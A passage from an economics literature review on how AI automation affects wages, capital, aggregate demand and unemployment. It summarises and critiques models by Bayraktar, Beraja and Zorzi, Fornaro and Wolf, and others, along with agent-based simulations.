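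*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) studies automation in an economy of such households, each of which is either low-skilled or high-skilled and moves between the two states at random. More automation lowers low-skilled pay and raises high-skilled pay. In the main version of the model, it also makes skills harder to gain and easier to lose.

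A household chooses its consumption c by weighing satisfaction now against the value of wealth later. For a high-skilled household with wealth k, the value V of its position satisfies

ρV_high(k) = max over c of { u(c) + V′_high(k) × (Rk + y_high − c) + q × [V_low(k) − V_high(k)] }

The first term on the right is the satisfaction from consuming c. The second is the household's saving (its income from wealth and work minus consumption) times the value of an extra unit of wealth. The third is the rate q at which households lose their skill, times the change in value when that happens. The household cannot go into debt, and it consumes up to the point where one more unit of consumption is worth as much as one more unit of wealth.

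These choices determine how quickly households at each level of wealth become richer or poorer. Bayraktar then solves for a stationary distribution, in which as many households enter each combination of wealth and skill as leave it. The share of households in each combination therefore stays constant, even as individual households move between them. The return on capital adjusts until the total wealth households want to hold equals the capital firms want to use.

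Automation can also generate rents, equal to what firms save by paying people for fewer tasks minus the cost of automating. Domestic households receive a share θ_E of these rents, which adds to the return on their wealth. The rest goes to others, such as foreign investors. The main value of θ_E is 0.45.

### Two scenarios with opposite results

Bayraktar compares the stationary economy without automation to two scenarios in which firms choose how much to automate. In the adverse scenario, automation eliminates much low-skilled work, makes skills harder to acquire and quickly makes existing capital obsolete. In the productivity-led scenario, automation raises productivity more, eliminates less low-skilled work and makes capital obsolete much more slowly. Two further simulations hold automation at the adverse scenario's level and change only its effect on skills.

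| | High-skilled share | Output | Capital | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 50% | 1.40 | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| Adverse scenario | 31% | 1.09 | 2.04 | 0.61 |
| Adverse, but no effect on skill mobility | 50% | 1.50 | 2.69 | 0.89 |
| Adverse, but skills become easier to gain | 69% | 1.82 | 2.90 | 1.16 |
| Productivity-led scenario | 35% | 2.01 | 4.14 | 1.47 |

In the adverse scenario, output falls by 22 percent, capital by 20 percent and consumption by 51 percent. In the productivity-led scenario, output rises by 44 percent, capital by 63 percent and consumption by 18 percent. Even then, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less than they would without automation, because their pay falls and they own little of the extra capital.

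The assumption about skills determines whether output and capital fall. If the mix of skills and the amount of capital did not change, the technology in the adverse scenario would raise output by about 5 percent, but the shift towards low-skilled workers turns that gain into a loss of about 16 percent. When Bayraktar reverses the assumption, so that AI helps people gain skills, output and capital end up well above their levels without automation.

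Consumption nevertheless remains 7 percent below its level without automation because of obsolescence. The economy in this case uses 55 percent of its output to replace worn-out and obsolete capital, compared with 15 percent without automation. In the adverse scenario itself, about half of the fall in consumption comes from lower output, more than a third from higher replacement costs and an eighth from the cost of automating.

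In the model, firms adopt this technology because they consider only their own profit, not how automation affects the life of existing capital or workers' chances of acquiring a skill.

Ownership of the rents has little effect on these totals. Raising the share of rents that reaches domestic households as a group (θ_E) from 0 to 0.60 increases consumption in the adverse scenario only from 0.602 to 0.611, because the rents are about 2 percent of output. The paper's abstract lists broader ownership among the reasons for the good outcome, but the calculated scenario for that outcome keeps θ_E at 0.45 and has slightly negative automation rents. θ_E also does not measure how evenly those households own the rents.

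### How much of the loss comes from uninsured risk?

In the adverse scenario, low-skilled pay falls from 0.67 to 0.15 and high-skilled pay rises from 1.12 to 1.59. Losing a skill therefore cuts a worker's pay by 91 percent, up from 40 percent. Households are so eager to save against this risk that the return on capital falls from 13.8 to 0.1 percent, even though they discount the future at 15 percent.

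Precautionary saving therefore supports the capital stock. If a single household owned everything and required a return equal to its impatience, then with the same technology, level of automation and shift in skills, capital would fall from about 2.3 to 0.8 and consumption from about 1.2 to 0.55. The adverse result comes from assumptions about skills and obsolescence that a modeller could also make with a representative household, so it does not depend on uninsured risk or differences in wealth. Differences between people reduce the fall in capital and determine who bears the loss.

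There is little evidence for those assumptions. Bayraktar has no direct estimate of how AI affects skill mobility or obsolescence, and describes the adverse scenario as a stress test. The high rate of impatience is a numerical choice, because lower values pushed households' savings towards the upper limit the program allows. The results compare long-run states and leave out the transition between them.

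The abstract of an earlier version, *The Demand Externality of Automation* (2026), described the automation that firms choose as potentially excessive. The July 2026 version does not make this claim. It states that calling an outcome inefficient requires comparing it with what a policymaker facing the same constraints could achieve, which the paper does not attempt.

### Where the United States stands

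Bayraktar also tries to place the current US economy between the two scenarios by calculating whether slightly more automation would raise or lower an index that adds household spending to the wages of exposed workers.

For every dollar of AI rent, the richest tenth of households receive 87.4 cents, in line with their share of company stock, and spend 0.8 percent of it. Everyone else receives 12.6 cents and spends 7.5 percent of it. Spending therefore rises by about 1.6 cents. Bayraktar adds 0.5 cents for broad gains in pay and subtracts 2.5 cents for the wages that exposed workers lose. The total is −0.36 cents, which puts the United States slightly on the adverse side of the boundary.

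This result is very weak evidence. The figures for stock ownership and spending come from data, but Bayraktar chose the 0.5 and 2.5 cents as illustrative inputs. Varying them within the paper's ranges gives totals from −1.9 to +1.6 cents. The total also depends on how the index weights spending against wages. With the weights Bayraktar uses in the main simulations, it would be −1.2 cents, more than three times as far from zero.

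The index also counts a dollar of lost wages in full but only the small part of a dollar of rent that the recipients spend. It does not measure obsolescence or skill mobility, and the assumptions about these two factors contribute most to the adverse scenario.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) makes a stronger case that firms automate too quickly. It studies the transition, when workers whose occupation is automated need time to find a new one and may spend part of that time unemployed or retraining. Their income drops and later partly recovers, as it does in studies of people who lose their jobs. They would like to borrow against their future pay but cannot borrow enough.

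Firms weigh present against future profits using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of workers who are free to save or borrow. Displaced workers value early income much more highly than this rate implies. Suppose a displaced worker consumes 60 now and will consume 90 in five years. With σ = 2 and ignoring impatience, a unit of consumption now is worth (90/60)² = 2.25 units in five years to this worker. At an interest rate of 4 percent, its market value is only 1.22 units.

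Automation lowers displaced workers' income early in the transition, while much of the gain in output comes later, after they have moved to other jobs. If slowing automation gave a displaced worker one more unit of income now and 1.5 units less in five years, the worker would be better off, but a firm would count the same trade as a loss.

The argument for slowing automation depends on both slow job changes and limited borrowing. If workers could change occupation immediately, their income would fall straight to its new level, and they would have no future recovery to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they would weigh present against future income the same way as everyone else. The argument also fails if the government can give displaced workers large enough transfers at the right time.

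Beraja and Zorzi prove that a tax on automation, combined with policies that influence how workers change jobs, can make displaced workers better off without harming anyone else. The market outcome is therefore inefficient in this sense, a possibility that Bayraktar's paper leaves open. The tax is justified only temporarily, because the problem disappears once workers have changed jobs.

They then calibrate a richer model to the American economy, including the wages of different occupations since 1980. Without a tax, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years, using a tax that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

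The published estimate of the overall gain is 0.20 percent, down from 4 percent in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper. On this estimate, the inefficiency is real but small for society as a whole. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker.

The gain from slowing AI may be smaller still. Beraja and Zorzi expect their argument to apply mainly to technologies such as industrial robots and automated checkouts, which displace people with few savings. They note that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. In British data from Rockall and colleagues, high earners are also much more likely than low earners to work in jobs exposed to AI.

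## Can moving income from workers to owners cause a slump?

In the previous section's models, firms sell everything they produce. But owners tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so automation that moves income from workers to owners could leave firms unable to sell all their output. Whether output falls depends on what happens to the money that owners save.

### When savings finance nothing

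Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, imagines an island where 10 owners employ 100 workers to catch fish and pick coconuts. Workers spend all their wages, while each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to picking coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. When machines take over coconut picking too, the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit mostly idle.

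In his numerical version, workers spend 90 percent of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20 percent. Households also have some baseline spending that does not depend on their income. Firms produce whatever people buy, so output Y equals total spending:

Y = baseline + [0.9 × labour share + 0.2 × (1 − labour share)] × Y

At first, baseline spending is 38 and the labour share is 60 percent. Households spend 62 percent of their income on top of the baseline, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. Cheaper goods raise the baseline only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Households now spend 23.5 percent of their income on top of the baseline, so output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

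This calculation assumes that savings finance no investment, so any income that owners do not spend on consumption goes unspent. Imas makes this assumption to isolate the effect of redistribution, and he answers the question in his title with "Probably not."

The result also depends on how quickly people run out of things they want to buy. If cheaper goods doubled the baseline to about 76, output would stay at 100 even with a labour share of 5 percent. Like Trammell, Imas expects people to keep inventing new things to buy, and owners could invest in these products. He also expects governments to act before output shrinks. In his view, weak demand could slow growth from AI but is unlikely to reverse it.

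Whether this shift in income lowers output depends on how much firms invest. In the earlier example of workers who save 10 percent of their income and owners who save 50 percent, automation moved 20 of income to owners and raised total saving from 22 to 30. If firms borrow the extra 8 and invest it, total spending does not change and output stays at 100. If firms still invest only 22, they cannot sell everything they make, so they cut production. Output falls until people save only 22, which is 30 percent of an output of about 73.

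Interest rates normally help prevent such a fall. Extra saving pushes them down, which encourages firms to invest and households to spend. Economists call the interest rate that keeps everyone employed the natural rate. When Imas adds investment to his example, he starts it at 15 percent of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep the total at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough and investment stays at 15 percent, output drops to about 37.

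### One technology, two outcomes

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a full model of this mechanism and find that the same technology can cause a slump or a boom, depending on the central bank. As in *Uneven Growth*, the tasks machines can do determine the capital share, which AI raises from 40 to 43 percent over a few years.

In the model, workers own nothing and spend all their wages, while the richest tenth of households own all the capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, and the richer they get, the larger the share of extra income they save. Money wages adjust slowly, so employment can fall when firms sell less.

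Workers spend everything they earn, so owners must buy the rest of output, either to consume or to invest. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at its old level, owners' spending depends only on their total income from capital. Their spending equals that income at only one level of income, which automation does not change. If owners earned 40 out of an output of 100 before automation, they still earn 40 afterwards. But their share of output has risen from 40 to 43 percent, so output must fall to 40/0.43, or about 93.

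The table gives the long-run results that follow from the paper's equations and parameters, with output and employment both starting at 100.

| | Before AI | Interest rate stays fixed | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

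In the slump, employment falls by 13 percent. People who keep their jobs earn slightly more, so those who lose their jobs bear the whole loss. In the boom, firms build up more capital, output rises by 10 percent, and workers as a group are about 5 percent better off. The long-run return differs by only 0.8 percentage points between the two outcomes.

Fornaro and Wolf assume the size of the boom by setting the productivity of machines so that output at full employment rises by 10 percent. They present the numbers as an illustration and do not predict a slump. They also note that if AI speeds up scientific discovery, people who expect faster growth may invest and spend more, which would raise demand.

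The slump in this model comes from a demand externality. A firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales, and the firm ignores this loss when it decides to automate. With the paper's numbers, automating a task cuts its cost by 23 percent. Firms that automate sell about a fifth more, even in the slump, while firms whose technology has not changed sell 7 to 8 percent less. If automation saved less than 7 percent, the firms that automated would lose sales too. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, because firms together sell less when each cuts its costs to sell more.

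### Inflation first, then the lower bound

Maintaining full employment can cause inflation at first. Suppose the capital share rose to 43 percent overnight, before firms could build any new machines. With the paper's numbers, output at full employment would rise by only 0.6 percent, while labour's share of it would fall from 60 to 57 percent. For firms to keep everyone employed, the real wage would have to fall by more than 4 percent. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices would have to rise by a similar amount.

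In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, automation takes several years and prices rise more gradually. As firms add capital, workers become more productive, real wages recover and inflation drops slightly below its target. A central bank that refuses to accept the early inflation has to keep interest rates higher, and some workers lose their jobs. The choice between inflation and unemployment is harder when automation displaces many workers but saves little money, because the small gain in productivity does little to hold prices down.

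The other obstacle appears after the boom in automation investment ends. The natural rate rises during the boom, then falls below its original level because workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption. Central banks cannot cut interest rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead. If the natural rate falls below this limit, spending stays too weak to employ everyone, and firms invest less because they expect poor sales.

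Fornaro and Wolf assume that safe bonds pay 5 percentage points less than capital, so the safe real rate starts at only 0.5 percent, and a fall of 0.8 points takes it just below zero. For simplicity, they place the lower bound on the real rate, but in practice it applies to the nominal rate. If people expect 2 percent inflation, a central bank that cuts its nominal rate to zero achieves a real rate of −2 percent, which is lower than this case requires. A larger shift of income to owners could still require a real rate below −2 percent.

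An employment subsidy helps with both problems. If the government pays 5 percent of firms' wage bills and funds this by taxing owners, workers' share of income rises from 57 back to 60 percent, which supports spending. Labour also becomes 5 percent cheaper for firms, which holds down prices. The subsidy encourages investment in a slump, because firms expect better sales, but discourages it at full employment, because workers consume more and the central bank has to raise interest rates. A payroll tax cut would have the same effects.

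Workers in this model cannot borrow. In reality, owners could lend their savings to people who want to spend more, which would postpone the shortfall. *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021), the source of Fornaro and Wolf's description of rich savers, shows why this does not solve the problem. Suppose owners lend workers 10 at 5 percent interest. Spending rises by up to 10 in the first year. After that, workers pay owners 0.5 in interest every year. With Imas's marginal propensities to consume (0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners), these payments lower total spending by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35 a year for as long as the debt lasts. Sustaining demand then requires more borrowing or lower interest rates, and large debts make the economy more dependent on both.

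### Why competing firms may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would lay off workers even if they could all see that layoffs would lose them customers. Their model has N identical firms, each with many tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for c, so using AI saves s = w − c. Firms automate their easiest tasks first, so once a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs an additional k × α.

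Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's goods, and owners spend nothing on them. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, for example through a new job or unemployment benefits. Each layoff therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firms share total sales equally, so a firm that replaces one worker loses only ℓ/N of its own revenue. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task no longer exceeds the lost revenue and the integration cost:

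s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together how much to automate, they would count the whole loss of sales:

s − ℓ − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

In the paper's example, AI costs 0.3 of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. With a wage of 1, the saving s is 0.7 and the lost spending ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. When there are many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, so they automate at a rate of about 0.7/k, twice the rate of 0.35/k that would maximize their combined profits. The table shows the results for k = 1.

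| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | +0.06 | −25% |
| Two | 53% | +0.05 | −37% |
| Seven | 65% | +0.02 | −46% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | −49% |

With very many firms, competition wipes out the entire gain in profits, while workers lose half their income. Foreseeing this doesn't change what firms do, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that held back on layoffs would still lose sales because of other firms' layoffs, and it would also give up its own savings.

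Profits can even fall below their original level if AI saves firms little. Suppose AI costs 0.8 of the wage and firms can install it at no extra cost. Replacing a worker then saves the firm 0.2 but reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. With two or more firms, every firm still replaces its whole workforce, and profits fall by 0.15 per task.

Despite these losses, the model does not produce a slump in output. In the basic version, each firm makes the same amount whether people or machines do the work, and the price falls until customers buy all of it. Weak demand therefore reduces profits and workers' incomes instead. In a version where AI produces more per task than a person, firms automate even further beyond the jointly best rate, because each hopes to take customers from its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices would then let people buy more, a gain their measure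 of welfare leaves out.

### Is an automation tax the only remedy?

A tax on each automated task can make firms take the lost sales into account. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on other firms, ℓ × (1 − 1/N). With many firms and the parameters above, it is 35 percent of the wage, or half of what a firm saves by automating a task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only such a tax removes the problem, and they compare it with several alternatives:

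- A universal basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount however much it automates, so it does not change the decision.
- A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same.
- Giving workers shares in their firms returns some profit to people who spend it. But with seven firms, even handing workers all the profits would lower automation only from 65 to 61 percent.
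- An agreement between firms works only if all of them join, and each would profit by breaking it.
- Retraining and benefits for displaced workers shrink the problem by raising η.

The conclusion does not always hold, even within the model. If displaced workers recover their whole income (η = 1), ℓ is zero and firms automate at the jointly best rate without a tax. If their new jobs pay more than the old ones, layoffs increase total spending and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report both results but consider full recovery unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past had large and lasting losses of income.

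The case for the tax also depends on money disappearing from the basic model, which is not stock-flow consistent (some payments have no recipient). Firms pay for AI and its installation, but nobody earns and spends this money. Owners also spend none of their profits on the industry's goods.

In an extension, owners spend part of their profits on these goods. If installing AI costs nothing extra, the loss of demand disappears once owners spend a fraction ℓ/s of their profits, which is half with the paper's parameters. With integration costs, firms in the extension still automate too much. The last tasks a firm automates save hardly more than they cost to integrate, so they add little to the profits owners could spend.

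But the integration costs are also somebody's income. Suppose the full wage of 1 that a firm stops paying goes to its owners, the company that supplies the AI and the engineers who install it. The displaced worker spends 0.35 less on the industry's goods. If the new recipients together spend 35 percent of the money on those goods, total sales do not change and there is no externality. If they spend 20 percent, the externality shrinks by more than half. Money that AI companies spend on new data centres would support demand in the economy as a whole, though it would not go directly to restaurants or clothes shops.

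Monetary policy weakens the argument further. The model covers one industry in a single period and has no central bank. A one-off boost to spending would not change firms' decisions, for the same reason that a basic income does not. But if a central bank responded to every fall in spending by cutting interest rates enough to keep total sales at their target, one firm's layoffs would no longer reduce other firms' revenue. In the example, the jointly best automation rate would then rise from 35 to 70 percent, the rate competing firms choose anyway. A central bank can stabilize only total spending, so some industries could still lose customers while others gain them.

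The paper therefore makes a good case for an automation tax only when demand is weak and neither the central bank nor the government can restore it. These objections don't apply to Beraja and Zorzi's argument for a temporary tax, because it depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow, not on lost sales.

### A stress test that adds debt

In Chen (2026), *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, weak sales push firms to automate faster, which lowers wages and reduces sales further. The creation of new tasks for people counteracts this spiral. If task creation keeps up with automation, the labour share does not fall. If it lags somewhat, the labour share declines and then levels off. If AI improves too quickly, the spiral overwhelms task creation and the labour share collapses. Chen describes the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast.

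The paper puts the limit on AI's yearly rate of improvement at

[(1 − βm)/(βm)] × f × [1 + ρ/(d × f)]

Here β is how much weak sales speed up automation, m is workers' MPC, f is how strongly AI progress displaces labour, ρ is the rate at which new tasks appear, and d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms automate. A stronger spiral lowers the limit, and faster creation of new tasks raises it.

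With the paper's values (β = 0.30, m = 0.85, f = 0.15, ρ = 0.002 and d = 0.80), the threshold is about 45 percent a year. Chen describes the most extreme scenario, in which AI improves by 40 percent a year, as explosive, but it would be stable by the paper's formula. A sign in the proof also contradicts the paper's story, because it means that a stronger response to weak sales makes the labour share return to its resting point faster. The threshold is therefore not usable as a warning level.

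The result depends more on the assumed spending rates than on the formula. If workers spend 85 percent of their income and owners 15 percent, a fall in the labour share from 56 to 46 percent lowers consumption by 7 percent of output. Chen acknowledges that studies put owners' marginal propensity to consume at 0.30 to 0.40. At 0.35, consumption would fall by 5 percent of output. The equations do not specify how investment or interest rates respond, so nothing in them offsets the fall in consumption.

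Chen also runs 2,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. In the median simulation, new tasks absorb the displaced workers. In about 14 percent of them, demand falls short by more than 30 percent. These figures depend on the chosen parameter ranges, so they are not estimates of how likely a crisis is.

The high earners whose jobs are exposed to AI spend a great deal. The top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, according to the estimates Chen collects. If their incomes fell by 10 percent and they cut their spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by about 5 to 6 percent, roughly as much as in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The fall would probably be smaller in practice, because many high earners have savings to draw on and own shares that could gain from AI.

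Many of these households also have large mortgages, and their repayments stay the same when their pay falls. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required debt payments has an estimated default risk of about 2 percent a year. The risk rises to 18 percent if income falls permanently by 20 percent, and to 40 percent if it falls by 30 percent. Losses on such loans could make banks and other lenders lend less, which would reduce spending even by people whose jobs are safe. This would threaten the whole financial system only if the income losses were permanent and affected many borrowers at once, and those borrowers could not renegotiate their loans.

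The speed of the government's response strongly affects the simulated outcomes. In a scenario where AI improves by 20 percent a year, transfers worth 10 percent of output keep the labour share above 40 percent if they begin within six months. Transfers worth 3 percent that begin after more than two years do not prevent a collapse. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes usually take one to three years to arrive, while central banks can act within weeks or months.

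### What a slump needs besides unequal spending

The fear of collapsing demand reached a wide audience in February 2026 through CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an investment newsletter's imagined report from a crisis in June 2028. Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that the income workers lose goes to someone else. In the scenario, the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, and owners of capital receive the difference. Output cannot rise while every kind of spending falls, and the owners consume some of their extra income and save the rest. These savings finance investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres.

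This rules out a boom in output that nobody buys, but it does not rule out a slump, because saving can equal investment at low output as well as at high output. In the example where firms keep investing 22, saving equals investment both when output is 100 and when it is 73. A rise in investment or consumption keeps output at the higher level when people want to save more.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) gives reasons to expect such a rise. Falling prices make people's existing wealth worth more, which encourages them to spend. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can still add money to the economy, and some of the people who receive it will want to invest. Interest rates become ineffective only when opportunities to invest and consume are very poor, which seems not to fit an economy with rapidly improving AI.

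The investment firm Citadel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), says a lasting fall in demand would require five conditions: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment to absorb savings, and no limits on the growth of computing power. These conditions are too strict as a general rule, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model a fall of 3 percentage points in the labour share is enough to cause a lasting slump if the central bank does not respond.

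Unequal MPCs alone do not cause a slump. In Bayraktar's model, households spend different fractions of extra income, but wages and prices adjust freely and all household savings become productive capital. Firms can therefore always sell what they produce, even when automation lowers output.

Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, find that automation causes unemployment even in a model with a single representative household, where MPCs cannot differ. Suppose customers spend 100 on an industry's goods and automation lowers workers' share of this from 60 to 57. If wages cannot fall, the industry can employ only 95 percent of its former workforce, even though customers spend as much as before.

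Their economy has two sectors, only one of which adopts AI. The central bank can restore full employment by cutting interest rates, but the cut also raises demand, and therefore prices, in the other sector, where everyone already has a job. When two AI technologies raise output equally, the necessary cut is 3.34 percentage points for one that replaces workers and 1.48 points for one that makes them more productive at their existing tasks. Wages and prices adjust fully after the first period, so the unemployment is temporary. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, by contrast, the different spending habits of workers and owners hold demand down permanently unless interest rates fall.

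A slump thus requires that wages or prices adjust slowly and that the central bank and government cannot or will not replace the missing spending. Differences in MPCs make the shortfall larger and longer-lasting. They also affect which policies work best, since a transfer to workers raises spending more than an equal transfer to owners.

So far, AI seems to be adding to demand. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes companies borrowing to invest, high share prices supporting consumption, and rising costs for memory chips and energy. These push up inflation, so the central bank may have to raise interest rates before AI delivers the expected productivity gains. Higher rates could lower share prices and hurt companies that borrowed to build data centres. A slump that began this way would come from disappointed investors and heavy debts,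 and could happen even if AI had moved little income from workers to owners.

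## What do agent-based simulations of automation show?

Whether automation causes a slump depends on how firms, workers and banks react when sales fall. Agent-based models represent these reactions as explicit rules and don't require supply to equal demand, so they can produce bankruptcies, unsold goods and unfilled vacancies. Published simulations of automation reach very different results, largely because they differ in a few rules about who spends, who invests and where money can go.

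### One period in a simulated economy

Caiani, Godin and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Based-Stock Flow Consistent Macroeconomics*, built a benchmark model for other economists to adapt. It contains households, firms that make consumer goods, firms that make machines, banks, a government and a central bank. Each period represents a quarter of a year and has 18 steps in a fixed order.

Each firm begins by forecasting its sales:

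new forecast = old forecast + λ × (actual sales − old forecast)

It then plans to meet that forecast and keep a reserve of goods equal to a fraction ν of expected sales:

planned output = (1 + ν) × expected sales − unsold goods

Suppose λ is 0.25, ν is 0.1, and a firm has been making and selling 100 units a quarter, with 10 in reserve. If sales drop to 80, the firm lowers its forecast to 95. It needs 104.5 units to meet that forecast and keep a 10 percent reserve, but it already has 30 unsold, so it plans to make 74.5. Its sales fell by 20 percent, but it cuts output by about 25 percent and fires the workers it no longer needs. It also lowers its profit margin to sell the extra stock.

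Firms that need money apply for loans from banks, which estimate the risk of default and may lend less than a firm asks for. Unemployed people look for work, and those who have been out of work for most of the past year ask for lower wages. Once firms have produced their goods, each household spends fixed fractions of its expected income and of its wealth. It compares prices at only a few randomly chosen sellers, which may run out of stock. Firms then pay interest, wages, taxes and dividends, and a firm that runs out of cash goes bankrupt.

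Every payment changes at least two balance sheets. When a firm pays a wage of 100, its bank deposit falls by 100 and the worker's rises by 100. If they use different banks, the firm's bank also transfers 100 of its reserves to the worker's bank. A model that records every payment this way is stock-flow consistent.

Many agent-based models replace a bankrupt firm with a new one without accounting for where its machines and cash come from. Each bankruptcy therefore adds money to the economy, which softens the slump the model is supposed to study. In the benchmark model, by contrast, households and depositors bear the cost of keeping the number of firms and banks constant.

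### What the method gains and risks

Households in most heterogeneous-agent models have rational expectations, which means that their forecasts of wages and interest rates are as accurate as the model allows. Moll (2024), who co-wrote *Uneven Growth*, argues against this assumption in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*. Interest rates depend on how wealth is distributed, so a family considering a mortgage would have to forecast the entire distribution. Economists have nicknamed the resulting problem the "Monster equation". It is hard to solve even with the best available methods, so ordinary households can hardly be solving it. Moll also finds it implausible that people forecast average wealth to predict interest rates, as they do in Krusell and Smith's model.

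He suggests that modellers let people forecast prices directly, for example by learning from experience. A good replacement should be easy to compute, fit the evidence on what people expect, and let expectations change when the economy or a policy changes. The last condition responds to the Lucas critique, the warning that behaviour observed under one policy may not continue under another.

Moll's criticism of rational expectations is only a partial argument for agent-based models. These models typically also drop the assumptions that people choose the best plan available to them and that prices balance supply and demand, both of which Moll wants to keep. His criticism applies mainly to economies that face unpredictable shocks. It has less force against comparisons of long-run states such as Bayraktar's, where the interest rate is constant and people need to know only one number.

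One drawback of fixed rules is that a household that always spends 85 percent of its wage does not save more when it fears that AI will take its job. In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, such precautionary saving keeps the capital stock from falling much further.

Agent-based models also have many parameters that data do not determine. Caiani and colleagues note that modellers often explore only settings close to their main scenario, and that almost none explain how they chose the agents' starting wealth and debts. They check that all accounts balance in their own model and compare its simulated data with real business cycles, firms and lending. The model matches many of the real patterns, but a different set of rules might match them too.

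*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming et al., 2026) replaces hand-written household rules with rules learned from survey data. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps with the real one by 94.9 percent. The model's forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 were within 0.8 percent of the actual figures, although adding a normal year's growth to the previous year's output would often come close too. Sudden changes, such as the one in the 2020 pandemic, were harder to predict. Rapid automation would be harder still, because it could put households in situations that past surveys do not cover.

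A simulation's rules can also decide its result in advance. New Consensus' *CrashLab*, an open-source simulator with 1 million households and 50,000 firms, lets users test policies against a "demand spiral" in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs. Whether a simulation produces such a spiral depends on whether its rules allow interest rates to fall and owners' savings to finance investment.

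### Moving between 464 occupations

Some agent-based simulations need fewer assumptions. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) simulates how displaced workers move between 464 American occupations, based on actual job changes from 2010 to 2017. In each period, employers dismiss some workers and open vacancies. Every unemployed worker applies for one job, and each vacancy goes to a randomly chosen applicant. Workers are more likely to apply to an occupation that has many vacancies and that people from their old occupation have often moved into.

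If an occupation receives *a* applications per vacancy, it fills on average a fraction 1 − e^(−*a*) of its vacancies. Suppose 100 workers apply for 100 vacancies, with both split equally between two occupations. About 63 workers find jobs. If instead 80 workers apply for 20 vacancies in one occupation and 20 apply for 80 in the other, only about 37 find jobs, although there are as many vacancies as workers in both cases.

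In the simulation, obstacles to changing occupation raise unemployment by roughly 29 percent, for example from 5 percent to about 6.5 percent. Because of these obstacles, an occupation's risk of automation is a poor guide to its workers' risk of unemployment. In an earlier version, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an estimated 72 percent chance of computerization, but long-term unemployment rises by 19 percent among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides. Childcare workers could face more competition even if no machine can do their job, because people displaced from other occupations may be able to do it. The Anthropic scenarios of Korinek and colleagues have only two groups of occupations, so they cannot show such differences.

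del Rio-Chanona and colleagues keep the total number of jobs constant by assuming that people in occupations that machines do not take over work shorter hours, which makes room for others. The simulation therefore shows how much unemployment automation can cause while workers find new jobs, but cannot show whether enough new jobs will appear. Wages do not respond either. If they fell in crowded occupations, employers there might hire more people.

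*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which AI agents build reputations and compete for tasks. Unlike a person, a successful agent can do many jobs at once. If every job requires the same skill, one agent can take over the whole market, but a wider variety of jobs spreads the work among more agents. A labour market with AI workers could therefore become far more concentrated than one with only human workers, even if workers' abilities differed by similar amounts in both.

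### Unemployment and household debt

*Technological unemployment and income inequality* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2019) models an economy in which labour-saving technology puts people out of work and spending determines output. Workers follow the same spending rule whether or not they have a job, so unemployed people can borrow to keep up their consumption. Repaying the debt reduces what they can spend later.

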